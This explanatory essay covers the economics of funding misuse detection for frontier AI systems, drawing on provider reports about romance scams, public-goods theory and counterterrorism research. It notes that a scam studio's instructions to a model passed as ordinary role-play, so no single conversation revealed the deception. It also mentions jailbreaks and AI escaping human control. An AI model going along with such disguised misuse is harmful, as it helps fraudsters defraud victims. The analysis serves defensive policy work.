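# Public funding for detecting and analysing misuse of frontier AI systems

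## What detecting and analysing AI misuse involves, and who pays for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, translate and program for ordinary customers can do the same for swindlers and hackers. Misuse detection means finding such harmful use, as it happens or afterwards. Threat analysis means working out who is misusing a system, how they do it, how much the AI helped and what they are likely to try next, then presenting the findings in a form that others can act on. The companies that run the systems do most of the detection, at their own expense. Governments pay for the police who hear from victims, and for some testing, analysis and outside research.

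A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as by having a chatbot write love letters for a romance scam. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, distinguishes misuse from malfunctions, in which the system itself fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, such as by giving a patient wrong medical advice.

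A provider is a company, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) or Anthropic (Claude), that runs an AI model for customers and can see how they use it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that customers of a closed model can reach it only through machines that the provider controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download them and run the model privately, without a provider seeing the use. Users can also remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Rescorla writes that the best Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, have historically trailed the frontier by six months to a year, and that some recent ones compete with it on certain tasks. Criminals may therefore be able to get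 help from open-weight models that, a year earlier, they could get only from models whose use a provider could monitor.

### A fraud from first prompt to payment

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes an unusually full account of a romance scam that the company named "Date Bait". The gang targeted young men in Indonesia and very likely worked from Cambodia.

The scam began when members of the gang asked ChatGPT to write promotional texts for an invented dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis". They ran the texts as paid social media advertisements aimed at men with an interest in golf, yachts and fine dining. A man who clicked on one reached a chatbot that the gang had instructed to play a flirtatious receptionist. After he chose from a menu of women and relationships, a link took him to the messaging app Telegram. There the gang combined automated replies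 with human staff, who used ChatGPT to keep up the romance, and steered him to a fake dating platform. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete tasks that each required a larger payment than the last, such as for a VIP card or a hotel deposit. Finally the gang invented fees to extract one large sum, which its members called the "kill". Once he had paid all he could, they blocked him.

The gang also used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and producing daily reports that put an estimated "kill" value beside each target. A few users asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The gang's messages suggested it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, because its main evidence was what the scammers had typed.

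### Four places to look for misuse

Before a model is released, testers can ask it to help with a crime and record what it does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes how the institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this. Its staff worked with other parts of government to write questions seeking technical help with crime. Some questions were openly harmful, while others also had innocent uses. Staff reworded the questions to build a larger set and put them to a range of models. Another AI model then graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers suggests weak refusal training.

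Such a test shows how a model behaves under controlled conditions, and testers can run it before anyone has lost money. It cannot show whether criminals will ask those questions, or whether the answers would help them much. AISI acknowledges that its tests of this kind used only single, text-based questions and measured only whether the model complied. "Date Bait" would have been hard to catch with such a test, since few people would expect a model to refuse to translate a flirtatious message. Providers pay for their own testing, and taxpayers pay for AISI's.

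**The provider's monitoring.** OpenAI could see the advertising copy, translated messages and staff reports, but not the money arriving in the gang's accounts, and it knew about the victims only from what the scammers pasted in. A provider sees even less when a gang uses several companies' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that built more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used Claude to run over 4,700 invented personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people. It also used another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers and an image model to make the profile pictures, so each provider could see only part of the fraud.

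Providers cannot see how models are used on private machines. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a telephone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the ban did not stop the finished platform, which ran on a local model. Providers pay for the monitoring they do.

Outside the AI provider, victims, banks, messaging platforms, security firms and police see the harm directly, through transfers, fake websites and phone numbers. In its figures for 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, recording 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, as the broadcaster KTVU reported in *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

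These observers usually cannot tell whether AI played any part. A man reading affectionate messages on Telegram, for example, cannot know whether a person or an AI wrote them. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI could confirm AI assistance in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion that people lost to investment scams, about 7%, and warned that its AI figures might be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that embarrassment keeps some victims from reporting at all. Public databases of AI incidents fill part of the gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says they surface incidents that providers' monitoring misses. However, they depend on press coverage and voluntary reports, so they cannot show how often misuse occurs. Taxpayers fund the police work, banks and platforms pay to protect their own customers,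 and security firms sell what they find.

**Combining evidence from different sources.** Another of OpenAI's Cambodian cases, "False Witness", shows what this could add. The scammers posed as law firms and as the FBI's complaint centre, and offered to recover money people had already lost to fraud. OpenAI saw the drafts of their messages, while the FBI heard from the public and issued an alert about the scam. For 2025 the FBI gathered more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams of all kinds, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion, according to the security professionals' association ASIS International. Estimating how much harm the AI-assisted part did would require both sets of evidence, because the complaints alone do not show which losses involved ChatGPT and OpenAI's records do not show who paid.

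Organisations do sometimes combine their information about misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later passed further signals to industry partners and authorities. Even so, the total losses remained unknown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names the general obstacles: protecting users' privacy, a lack of infrastructure for sharing findings, and a lack of tools for working out the effects of AI use from usage data.

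It is also not settled who pays for this joint work. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) is about a different danger, AI systems that escape human control, but part of its diagnosis applies here. Providers see odd patterns but have no mandate to investigate them, and the independent monitors who do have a mandate lack the data. Those monitors also rely on short-term grants and depend on the companies they are watching. In fraud cases, police do have powers to demand records, but they need a reason to use them. Some public money is available to outside researchers. For example, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* announced grants of up to £200,000 to academics and non-profits for safety and security research in general.

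### How a provider detects misuse

Providers have to begin with automation because of the volume of use. Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise a type of content, check users' requests and the model's answers and flag whatever looks harmful. Some leads come from elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, lists its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources alongside its detection tools.

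A flag alone does little to establish misuse. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, and a worried recipient may paste in the same text that a scammer wrote. It is just as easy to miss real misuse. In the dating-app fraud, the studio's instructions to Claude read like an ordinary role-play, and Anthropic found that no single conversation revealed the deception.

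Human investigators take over the harder cases. They look across many conversations, link accounts that appear to belong to one group, and try to establish what the group is doing and, where the evidence allows, who is behind it. Anthropic (2025) described its investigators as a safety net for harms that its routine detection had missed. After an investigation, the provider can warn, suspend or ban the users, and adjust its classifiers to catch similar activity sooner.

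Detection and analysis run at very different scales. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This total covers every sort of rule-breaking, including use from countries the company does not serve. Users lodged 52,000 appeals and won 1,700 of them, about 3%, but most banned users never appealed, so the true error rate is unknown. To study hackers' methods closely, Anthropic worked from summaries of 832 banned accounts collected over a year.

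The last step is to decide whether to tell anyone. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) traces a private conversation from automated flag to staff review, then to the police and perhaps to a court. The paper examines 27 public documents from six large US AI companies. No company disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to report a user, or whether it would inform the user afterwards. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but the company itself makes the first judgement about whether to report threats of violence.

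### Public goods, club goods and externalities

Whether firms will do enough of this work depends partly on what kind of good it is. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. A storm warning on the radio is an example, because one fishing crew can listen without taking anything from another, and the broadcaster cannot keep the warning from a crew that did not pay for it.

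People can also share a club good without using it up, but the supplier can exclude outsiders. With subscription television, for example, a million households can watch the same film, and the company can cut off any household that stops paying.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on other people and that the decision-maker has no financial reason to consider. For example, smoke from a factory dirties the neighbours' washing, but this cost doesn't appear in the factory's accounts. An externality can also be beneficial, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door.

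### Blocking, warning and publishing

Arguments over whether AI companies "do enough about misuse" tend to merge three products that cost different amounts and benefit different people.

Blocking a user protects the provider's own service, and the provider can do it alone. Much of the benefit is an externality, because the people a blocked scammer would have cheated next are seldom the provider's customers. How long that benefit lasts depends on where the blocked user goes. Anthropic banned one operator who resold access to its models, but the operator was back within days.

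Sharing a warning means passing on something specific, such as a web address, an account name or a threat, to somebody able to act on it. A company can block a user without passing on a warning. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence and did not tell the police; in February 2026, as Cheon and colleagues recount, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings, and reporting can also expose a person who only wrote angry words to a criminal investigation. In economic terms, a warning can be a public good, open to anyone, or a club good, shared within a group. Anthropic published some of the dating-app studio's web addresses for anyone to use, which made them a public good. It left the publisher identities behind the apps' store listings off that public list and passed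 them directly to Apple and Google, which made them closer to a club good.

Publishing an analysis means explaining a method of misuse so that others can recognise it elsewhere. OpenAI's account of "Date Bait" is useful to banks, police forces and rival AI companies, none of which paid for it. Scammers can read it too, so the publisher has to leave out some details.

A provider could ban millions of accounts while warning few people and publishing little, and its enforcement figures would be the same as if it had done more of both. The case for public money therefore has to be made separately for blocking, warning and publishing, and in each case it depends on how much firms will do without that money.

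## Economic theory: why firms may supply too little detection and analysis

Economic theory predicts that a firm will do some work, but too little, when much of the benefit goes to others. In a simplified case, the theory also gives the size of the shortfall.

### Samuelson's condition

In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out a rule for the right amount of a public good. The rule compares marginal benefit, which is what one more unit is worth to somebody, with marginal cost, which is what one more unit costs to produce. A shopper stops buying bread when the next loaf is worth less to them than its price. Many people can use the same unit of a public good, however, so the next unit is worth the sum of its values to all of them. Samuelson's condition is that society should keep adding units until this sum has fallen to the marginal cost:

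MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Suppose five organisations can use analysis of how fraudsters misuse AI: the provider whose service the fraudsters used, a rival provider, a bank, a messaging platform and a police force. Each values the next unit of analysis at 10 − q, where q is the number of units that already exist. The value falls as q rises because analysts address the most pressing questions first. Each unit costs 8.

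A provider that considers only its own benefit buys analysis until the benefit of another unit, 10 − q, falls to its cost of 8, which gives 2 units. If it counted the benefit to all five organisations, it would continue until 5 × (10 − q) = 8, which gives 8.4 units. The other four organisations will not buy the extra units, because a third unit is worth less than 8 to each of them too. Going from 2 units to 8.4 would cost 51.2 and benefit the five organisations by a total of 153.6, but none of them has a reason to pay for it alone.

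If taxpayers pay instead, the calculation changes a little. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) states the condition for a world in which taxes do not alter people's decisions, such as how much to work. If raising 8 in tax does a further 2 of damage to the economy, a unit costs society 10 and the efficient amount falls from 8.4 units to 8. Officials would also have to find out what the analysis is worth to each organisation, which is difficult because an organisation that expects a bill based on its answer has a reason to understate the value.

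### How the shortfall differs between blocking, warning and publishing

Samuelson's condition also applies to private goods. James Buchanan's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* gives the example of a person's bread, which is worth nothing to the neighbours. The sum of everyone's valuations is therefore the buyer's own, so the market supplies the right amount on its own. Detecting and analysing misuse lies somewhere between bread and a pure public good, depending on how much of the benefit goes to the firm that pays for it.

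Changing only the provider's share of the benefit in the example can show how much this matters. The combined benefit of the next unit stays at 5 × (10 − q) and the cost stays at 8.

| Provider's share of the benefit | Units it buys | Shortfall from 8.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 0 | 8.4 |

Blocking probably belongs in the upper half of the table when the misuse also threatens the provider, for example when someone resells access to its models. It belongs lower when the victims are outsiders, as in the "Date Bait" romance scam.

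Publishing an analysis belongs near the bottom, since most of the benefit goes to readers who pay nothing and the provider has to disclose that criminals have found its product useful. The efficient amount of publishing is a little lower than in the example, because criminals also learn from the reports. If each unit caused 3 worth of harm this way, the efficient amount would be 7.8 units, still far more than a provider would choose.

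Warnings are different because a group can share them and shut out anyone who does not contribute. Suppose all five organisations join such a group and each pays 1.6 per unit. Their fees together cover the unit cost of 8, and each member wants 8.4 units, which is the efficient amount. If only three join, they will buy 7.3 units, which is close to efficient, but the other two organisations will receive nothing. Most of the loss comes from shutting those two out. Letting them see the existing warnings would be worth about 93 to them and cost almost nothing. Producing the missing 1.1 units as well would add a net benefit of only about 3.

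For publishing, public money would therefore have to pay for the analysis itself. For warnings, it might achieve more by bringing in organisations, such as small banks, that cannot afford to join or have nothing to offer in exchange. The case for paying providers to block users is weakest where providers already have good reasons to do so.

### Total effort, the weakest link and the best shot

The example assumes that a unit of work does the same good whoever performs it and that everyone's units add up. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that some public goods depend instead on the smallest or largest contribution. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies all three cases to computer security and illustrates them with a walled city. If many builders work on one wall, the city's safety may depend on their total effort. If the wall varies in height, safety depends on the lowest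 point (the "weakest link"), because attackers will climb there. If the city has several walls, one behind another, safety depends only on the highest (the "best shot").

In Varian's model, each party weighs the cost of its effort against its own gain from a more reliable system. When reliability depends on total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. The others free ride, meaning that they benefit without contributing. Total effort is always below the efficient amount, and the gap grows with the size of the group. If a sixth organisation joined the five in the example, the efficient amount would rise from 8.4 units to 8.7, but the group would still buy only 2.

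Piecing together a fraud that runs across several services, as the dating-app studio's did, depends mostly on total effort, because each company can add something from its own records. In such cases, public money can easily displace private money. If a government bought the first 2 units of analysis in the example, the provider would have no reason to buy any, and the total would remain at 2. Public funding helps only if it pays for work that the firm would not otherwise do, and officials cannot easily tell which work that is.

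Varian also found that the work may fall to a party other than the one that can do it most cheaply. A police force, for example, may have the most to gain from an analysis that the provider could produce more cheaply because it already holds the records. Public money might then be better spent on analysis by the provider, or on access to its records, than on having police reconstruct the same events from victims' complaints.

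Blocking comes closer to the weakest-link case when a banned user can move to a less careful provider. Extra effort by the most careful company then does little for the public, and the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of protection for everyone. Free riding is less tempting, because a party that cuts its effort also lowers its own protection. Varian found that identical parties could reach the efficient level without outside help, but AI providers are far from identical. Public money would do the most good at small providers with few investigators, for example by giving them detection tools that larger companies have already built. It would not help with open-weight models that criminals run themselves.

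The effect of blocking a user also depends on the crime. A romance scammer has plenty of alternatives, because almost any chatbot can write a love letter. A hacker who needs one of the few strongest models has fewer, so blocking by the leading companies is more effective.

Explaining a new method of misuse is closest to the best-shot case, because once one team has published a clear account of a scam, a second account adds little. Varian, summarising Hirshleifer's results, says that efficient provision in this case generally involves only the parties with the lowest costs. A funder would do better to support one or two capable teams than to divide the same sum among twenty. However, a second team can still add something if it holds different evidence. A bank or police force, for example, might have been able to check the "Date Bait" gang's earnings. Checking an analysis against other records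 is closer to the total-effort case.

Experiments suggest that people cooperate somewhat more than these models predict. Glenn Harrison and Hirshleifer tested all three rules on volunteers in the 1980s. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* reports that free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, as they had expected. It also notes that people generally free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Companies with shareholders differ from laboratory volunteers, so the ranking of the three rules is probably a safer guide to AI firms than the amount of cooperation.

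The last part of Varian's paper adds an attacker who also chooses how much effort to make. If defence is cheap relative to what the defender would lose, and attack is expensive relative to what the attacker would gain, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. In the opposite case, the defender has to make as much effort as it can while the attacker keeps trying. In this model, a provider that loses little from a fraud has little incentive to defend against it, even if its detection tools are cheap. Counting the victims' losses as well as the provider's own could be enough to reverse the outcome.

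### Two models of sharing security information

If firms warn each other about what they find, each might do less work of its own. Economists studied this possibility in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to set up information-sharing centres for computer security.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each protect one set of data. A breach costs a firm a fixed amount. The chance of a breach falls as the firm spends more on security, and as the other firm spends more and shares the results, though each additional dollar helps less than the last. To concentrate on free riding, the model leaves out any gain a firm might make from the other's misfortune.

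In the simplest version, what a firm learns from its partner is a perfect substitute for its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 alone, and sharing gives each half the value of the other's spending. Each will then spend 6.7 and receive the equivalent of 3.3 from its partner, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

In the general version, firms that share never spend more than they would alone, because the partner's findings reduce the benefit of their own spending. Sharing can make a breach either less or more likely. Under one formula in the paper, the chance of a breach is 1 ÷ [(x + 1)(y + 1)], where x is the firm's spending and y is the value of what its partner shares. If a breach would cost 100, a firm without help spends 9 and faces a 10% chance of a breach. With help worth 3, it spends only 4, and the chance falls to 5%. With a different formula, Gordon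 and colleagues found that sharing reduced a firm's spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and slightly raised the chance of a breach, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm was still better off, because its savings exceeded the increase in its expected losses.

All of this assumes that somebody enforces the sharing. If each firm chooses how much to share, the only stable outcome in the model is that neither shares anything. A firm gains nothing directly by informing its partner, and a well-informed partner cuts its own spending and so has less to offer in return. The evidence available in 2003 was thin but consistent with this. In a 2002 survey cited in the paper, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% notified a sharing centre.

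Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two competing firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Customers prefer a firm they consider secure, and are also reassured if it learns from its rival. However, sharing can drive customers away if information about a firm's weaknesses leaks.

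If the reassurance is strong enough, sharing and investment reinforce each other, and when one firm does more of either, the other does more of both. Firms with similar products share more, because stronger demand reduces price-cutting between close rivals. Even so, the two firms share and invest less than would be best for society, since neither counts the full benefit to its rival or to consumers. An industry body that maximised its members' joint profits would bring sharing and investment closer to the best level for society, but not all the way. Gal-Or and Ghose warn that if such a body also helped its members agree on prices, it could leave society worse off.

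The two models give different results for security spending because their assumptions about customers differ. Sharing lowers a firm's own spending when the partner's findings replace its own work and customers do not reward extra security, but it can raise spending when customers do reward it. The case for higher spending is also weaker if security costs grow with sales, because shared findings then lower the rival's costs and lead it to compete harder on price.

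Neither economic model accounts for losses to outsiders. In the first, a careless firm pays for its own breach, and in the second it loses customers. Someone defrauded by a gang on Telegram may never have used the AI system that wrote the messages, in which case the provider neither pays for the loss nor loses a customer. Both models therefore probably overstate a provider's incentive to look for fraud. They fit jailbreaks (ways of getting an AI system to ignore its safeguards) better, because businesses that have built products on the system have their own reasons to worry about them.

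### Why firms pay for some of this work anyway

Anthropic bans many accounts and OpenAI publishes a lot about misuse, so the simple theory fits the evidence poorly if it implies that companies will do almost nothing. Companies have several private motives for detecting and analysing misuse, some of them strong.

Reputation is the most obvious incentive. Gal-Or and Ghose mention the online retailer Egghead.com, which hackers broke into in 2000. Customers were angry that the company had put them at risk, and their backlash contributed to its eventual bankruptcy. An AI company can also suffer a scandal over harm to people it has never dealt with, but only if somebody discovers that its model played a part. In most frauds the victim cannot tell, so the provider may be the only party that could cause a scandal, by disclosing the misuse. Reputation therefore encourages providers to block misuse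 quietly more reliably than it encourages them to publish what they find.

Liability and regulation can have a similarly uneven effect. Fear of lawsuits from victims gives a company a reason to stop dangerous users, but it can also make the company reluctant to share records of what it knew. Where the law requires reports, as US law does for child sexual abuse material, companies must make them whether or not they benefit. That duty doesn't apply to types of misuse the law leaves out.

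Some firms sell threat information. A security company can restrict its reports to subscribers, which makes the analysis a club good and solves the problem of getting paid. It will naturally study the threats that worry paying clients. A bank can buy a subscription, but the targets of romance scams are scattered and mostly do not know they need one.

Commercial firms also give some work away, often to attract business. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched a free public tracker with 17 benchmarks of model behaviour and how well safeguards hold (Gray Swan 2026). It pays for these public tests itself and charges AI companies for private ones. The tracker is a public good that a profit-seeking firm produced without a subsidy. However, it measures what models will do under test, and finding criminals requires users' records, which Gray Swan does not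 have.

Companies sometimes give up revenue as well. According to Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Anthropic slowed the release of its model Mythos 5 in spring 2026 because it considered the model's hacking abilities too hazardous. A company might do this out of conscience or to avoid a disaster that would ruin it. Either way, it values preventing harm more than the simplest version of the theory allows.

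These motives make the shortfall smaller, chiefly in blocking. But companies themselves say more shared work is needed. In August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter on AI-powered hacking. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the signatories asked governments to share intelligence and provide funding, and the leading AI developers to provide significant funding, but named no sums. Companies that would benefit from public spending have an interest in saying it is needed.

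In the same month, over 120 technology organisations in a group convened by the chipmaker NVIDIA published plans for a confidential exchange of findings about AI security incidents. Organisations often investigate such incidents internally and don't share the useful lessons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The exchange would cover accidents and near misses as well as attacks, and might publish detection rules for anyone to use.

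### The Frontier Model Forum as a club

The largest AI companies already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. This information is a club good because every member can use, for example, a description of a new jailbreak, and the Forum can keep it from non-members.

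The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking. Members may use this information only for safety and security purposes, such as improving their detection systems.

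This scope leaves out much everyday misuse. A warning about the "Date Bait" gang, for example, would not clearly fit any of the three categories, because the gang did not break into ChatGPT and translating flirtatious messages would probably not count as a dangerous capability. The Forum argues that the narrow scope keeps the information useful to the specialists who receive it, and so keeps members taking part. That is plausible, but with so narrow a scope, the Forum's existence is weak evidence that companies are sharing enough about fraud.

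Sharing is also fragile because, according to the Forum, companies hold back if they expect it to expose them to regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum built legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and comply with competition law before much sharing could begin. An alleged leak can also end cooperation. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in January 2003 a security firm, Next Generation Software Services, accused CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government, of passing its findings to third parties. The firm later cut its ties with the centre.

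The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols and used them to improve their systems. This counts against Gordon and colleagues' most pessimistic prediction, that firms will share nothing when sharing is voluntary. However, the Forum gives no figures for how much each member contributes or how much misuse the exchange has stopped, so the extent of free riding among members is unclear.

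Members also cooperate on a problem that costs them money. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Forum to detect competitors, especially in China, that train cheap imitations on the answers of American models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports, citing an unnamed source, that US officials have estimated this copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. Rivals can evidently set up joint detection when they bear the losses themselves. The companies also regard copying as a security risk, so their motive is not purely commercial, but a scam victim's losses give them no comparable reason to cooperate.

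The natural way to share a club's benefits more widely is to admit more members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies and is exploring arrangements with governments. Sharing everything publicly would be a mistake, because a working jailbreak is as useful to criminals as to defenders. The Forum does publish material that is safe to release, such as the draft scale for rating jailbreaks that it issued in November 2026, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale scores jailbreaks from zero to three on how much capability they unlock, how widely they apply, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to discover. Any company can adopt the scale without joining the Forum, and the Forum benefits if many do, because a common scale is of little use to a single firm.

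### How far the public-good label fits

This work is only partly a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, makes the usual argument that companies bear the cost of safety measures, cannot capture all the benefits and can free ride on one another. But the paper distinguishes the safety that everybody enjoys from the resources that produce it. Computing power, research money and skilled people are rivalrous, meaning that using them for one purpose leaves less for others, and those who control them can withhold them. Knowledge spreads much more freely, although patents and trade secrets can restrict it for a time.

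The same division applies to misuse work. An investigator who spends a week on a gang in Cambodia cannot spend that week on another gang. The provider can refuse access to its records, and privacy law may require it to. Only the finished analysis is close to a pure public good, and only once someone publishes it. A government that wants more published analysis therefore has to pay for scarce staff and arrange access to private data.

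In one respect, detection fits the label better than much other safety work. Blomquist and colleagues worry that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, which gives countries and companies a reason to keep it secret. They list tools for detecting harmful content among the work that people can separate from such advances, so a company can share a fraud classifier, for example, without revealing much to a competitor.

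Their most important objection is that if safety is everybody's concern, the public may expect less of the companies that build the most powerful systems. Companies might also invest less if others expected them to bear the costs and give away the results. The objection is especially strong for misuse because the provider sells the service that the criminal uses. Clean water downstream of a chemical works is a public good, but that does not show that taxpayers should pay for the works' filters. Similarly, Samuelson's condition can show that five organisations need 8.4 units of analysis when they have 2, but not whether the money should come from taxpayers, a levy on providers or the provider whose model the criminals used.

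## What the economics of counterterrorism adds

In Varian's model of computer security, the attacker chooses only how much effort to make. Real attackers also choose where to strike, so protecting one target or service can move them to a less protected one. Economists who study terrorism have modelled this displacement since the 1980s, and their work helps show what society gains when an AI provider bans a user.

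### Guarding targets and weakening attackers

The economist Todd Sandler and his co-authors distinguish defensive measures from proactive ones. Defensive measures, such as fences and luggage scanners, make an attack harder or less likely to succeed. Proactive measures weaken the attackers, for example by capturing them or destroying their bases. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) counts gathering intelligence as proactive. In these terms, blocking a scammer's account is defensive, while threat analysis that helps police arrest the scammer is proactive.

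*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) sets out a small game for each approach. Countries A and B face the same terrorists, and each either acts or does nothing. In the guarding game, a country that increases its protection gains 6, but both countries lose 4. The guarded country loses because it pays for the protection and its citizens may be attacked abroad instead. The other country loses because the guards deflect attacks onto it. In the weakening game, a country that strikes at the terrorists loses 6, but both countries gain 4 because the group becomes less dangerous.

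| Who acts | Guarding: result for A, B | Weakening: result for A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −2, −2 | 2, 2 |
| Only A | 2, −4 | −2, 4 |
| Only B | −4, 2 | 4, −2 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Country A does better by guarding, whether or not B guards. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B does nothing, and −2 instead of −4 if B guards too. B faces the same choice, so both guard and end up with −2 each, although they would have had 0 if neither had acted. In the weakening game, A does better by staying out. It gets 0 instead of −2 if B does nothing, and 4 instead of 2 if B strikes. B again faces the same choice, so both stay out and miss a gain of 2 each. Both games are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been.

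In *Counterterrorism*, Arce and Sandler (2005) modelled governments that could guard targets, weaken terrorists or do both, and found that they lean towards guarding. Countries often guard too much because much of the benefit goes to the country that pays for it, and they usually do too little to weaken terrorists because that benefits every potential target. The preference for guarding can disappear if terrorists attack one government far more often than the others, presumably because that government then gains enough from weakening them to justify the cost. An AI company whose model attracted most of the misuse might have a similar reason to pursue the criminals behind it.

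The prediction that countries will guard too much depends on who gets hurt. A country may guard too little if the terrorists on its soil mainly attack foreigners. Sandler's example is the Greek group 17 November, which attacked American, NATO and other foreign targets in Greece. It carried out 146 attacks and murdered 22 people between 1973 and 2002, when the first arrests followed an accidental explosion. Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global Terrorism*, found that countries guard too much when only their interests at home are at risk, and too little when terrorism is global. In both cases, countries do too little to weaken terrorists.

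An AI provider is often in a position like Greece's, because scammers use its service but most of their victims are elsewhere.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

The best-known evidence of displacement in terrorism comes from airports. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports in other countries soon followed. Before then, hijackings worldwide averaged more than 16 a quarter.

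Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to examine six policies. Their method relates the number of attacks of each type to recent counts of all types, then estimates how these numbers changed when a policy began. It can therefore detect a rise in kidnappings that accompanies a fall in hijackings.

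After the detectors arrived, there were 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve aircraft and 7 more assassinations. Threats and incidents involving diplomats also fell, so these figures do not show a net increase of 5 incidents a quarter. The counts do not measure how much harm each incident did, since a hijacking may endanger a hundred passengers and end without a death.

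Something similar happened after the United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976. Attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but terrorists assassinated more diplomats and military personnel who had left the protected buildings. Terrorists also got around the airport detectors by carrying plastic guns and bottles of flammable liquid.

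The fall in hijackings is better established than the displacement. *Testing a rational choice model* used a different statistical method and also found that new hijacking attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and police checks. The displacement estimate is harder to confirm because detectors spread around the world so quickly that few unaffected countries were left for comparison. Anything else that changed in early 1973 could have contributed to the rise in other attacks. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, concludes only that the detectors may have displaced attacks, and reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism.

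There is even less evidence that weakening terrorists works as well as the theory suggests. Sandler argues that cutting their resources should reduce every type of attack. But terrorism returned to its usual level within nine months of the Israeli raids he reviews, and it rose temporarily after the American raid on Libya in 1986. Countries may do too little to weaken terrorists overall and also choose methods that fail.

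### Hidden and visible car trackers

Car theft provides better evidence because it is common and insurers record it in detail. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car that police can activate and follow if the car is stolen. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one. LoJack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 American markets by the end of 1994.

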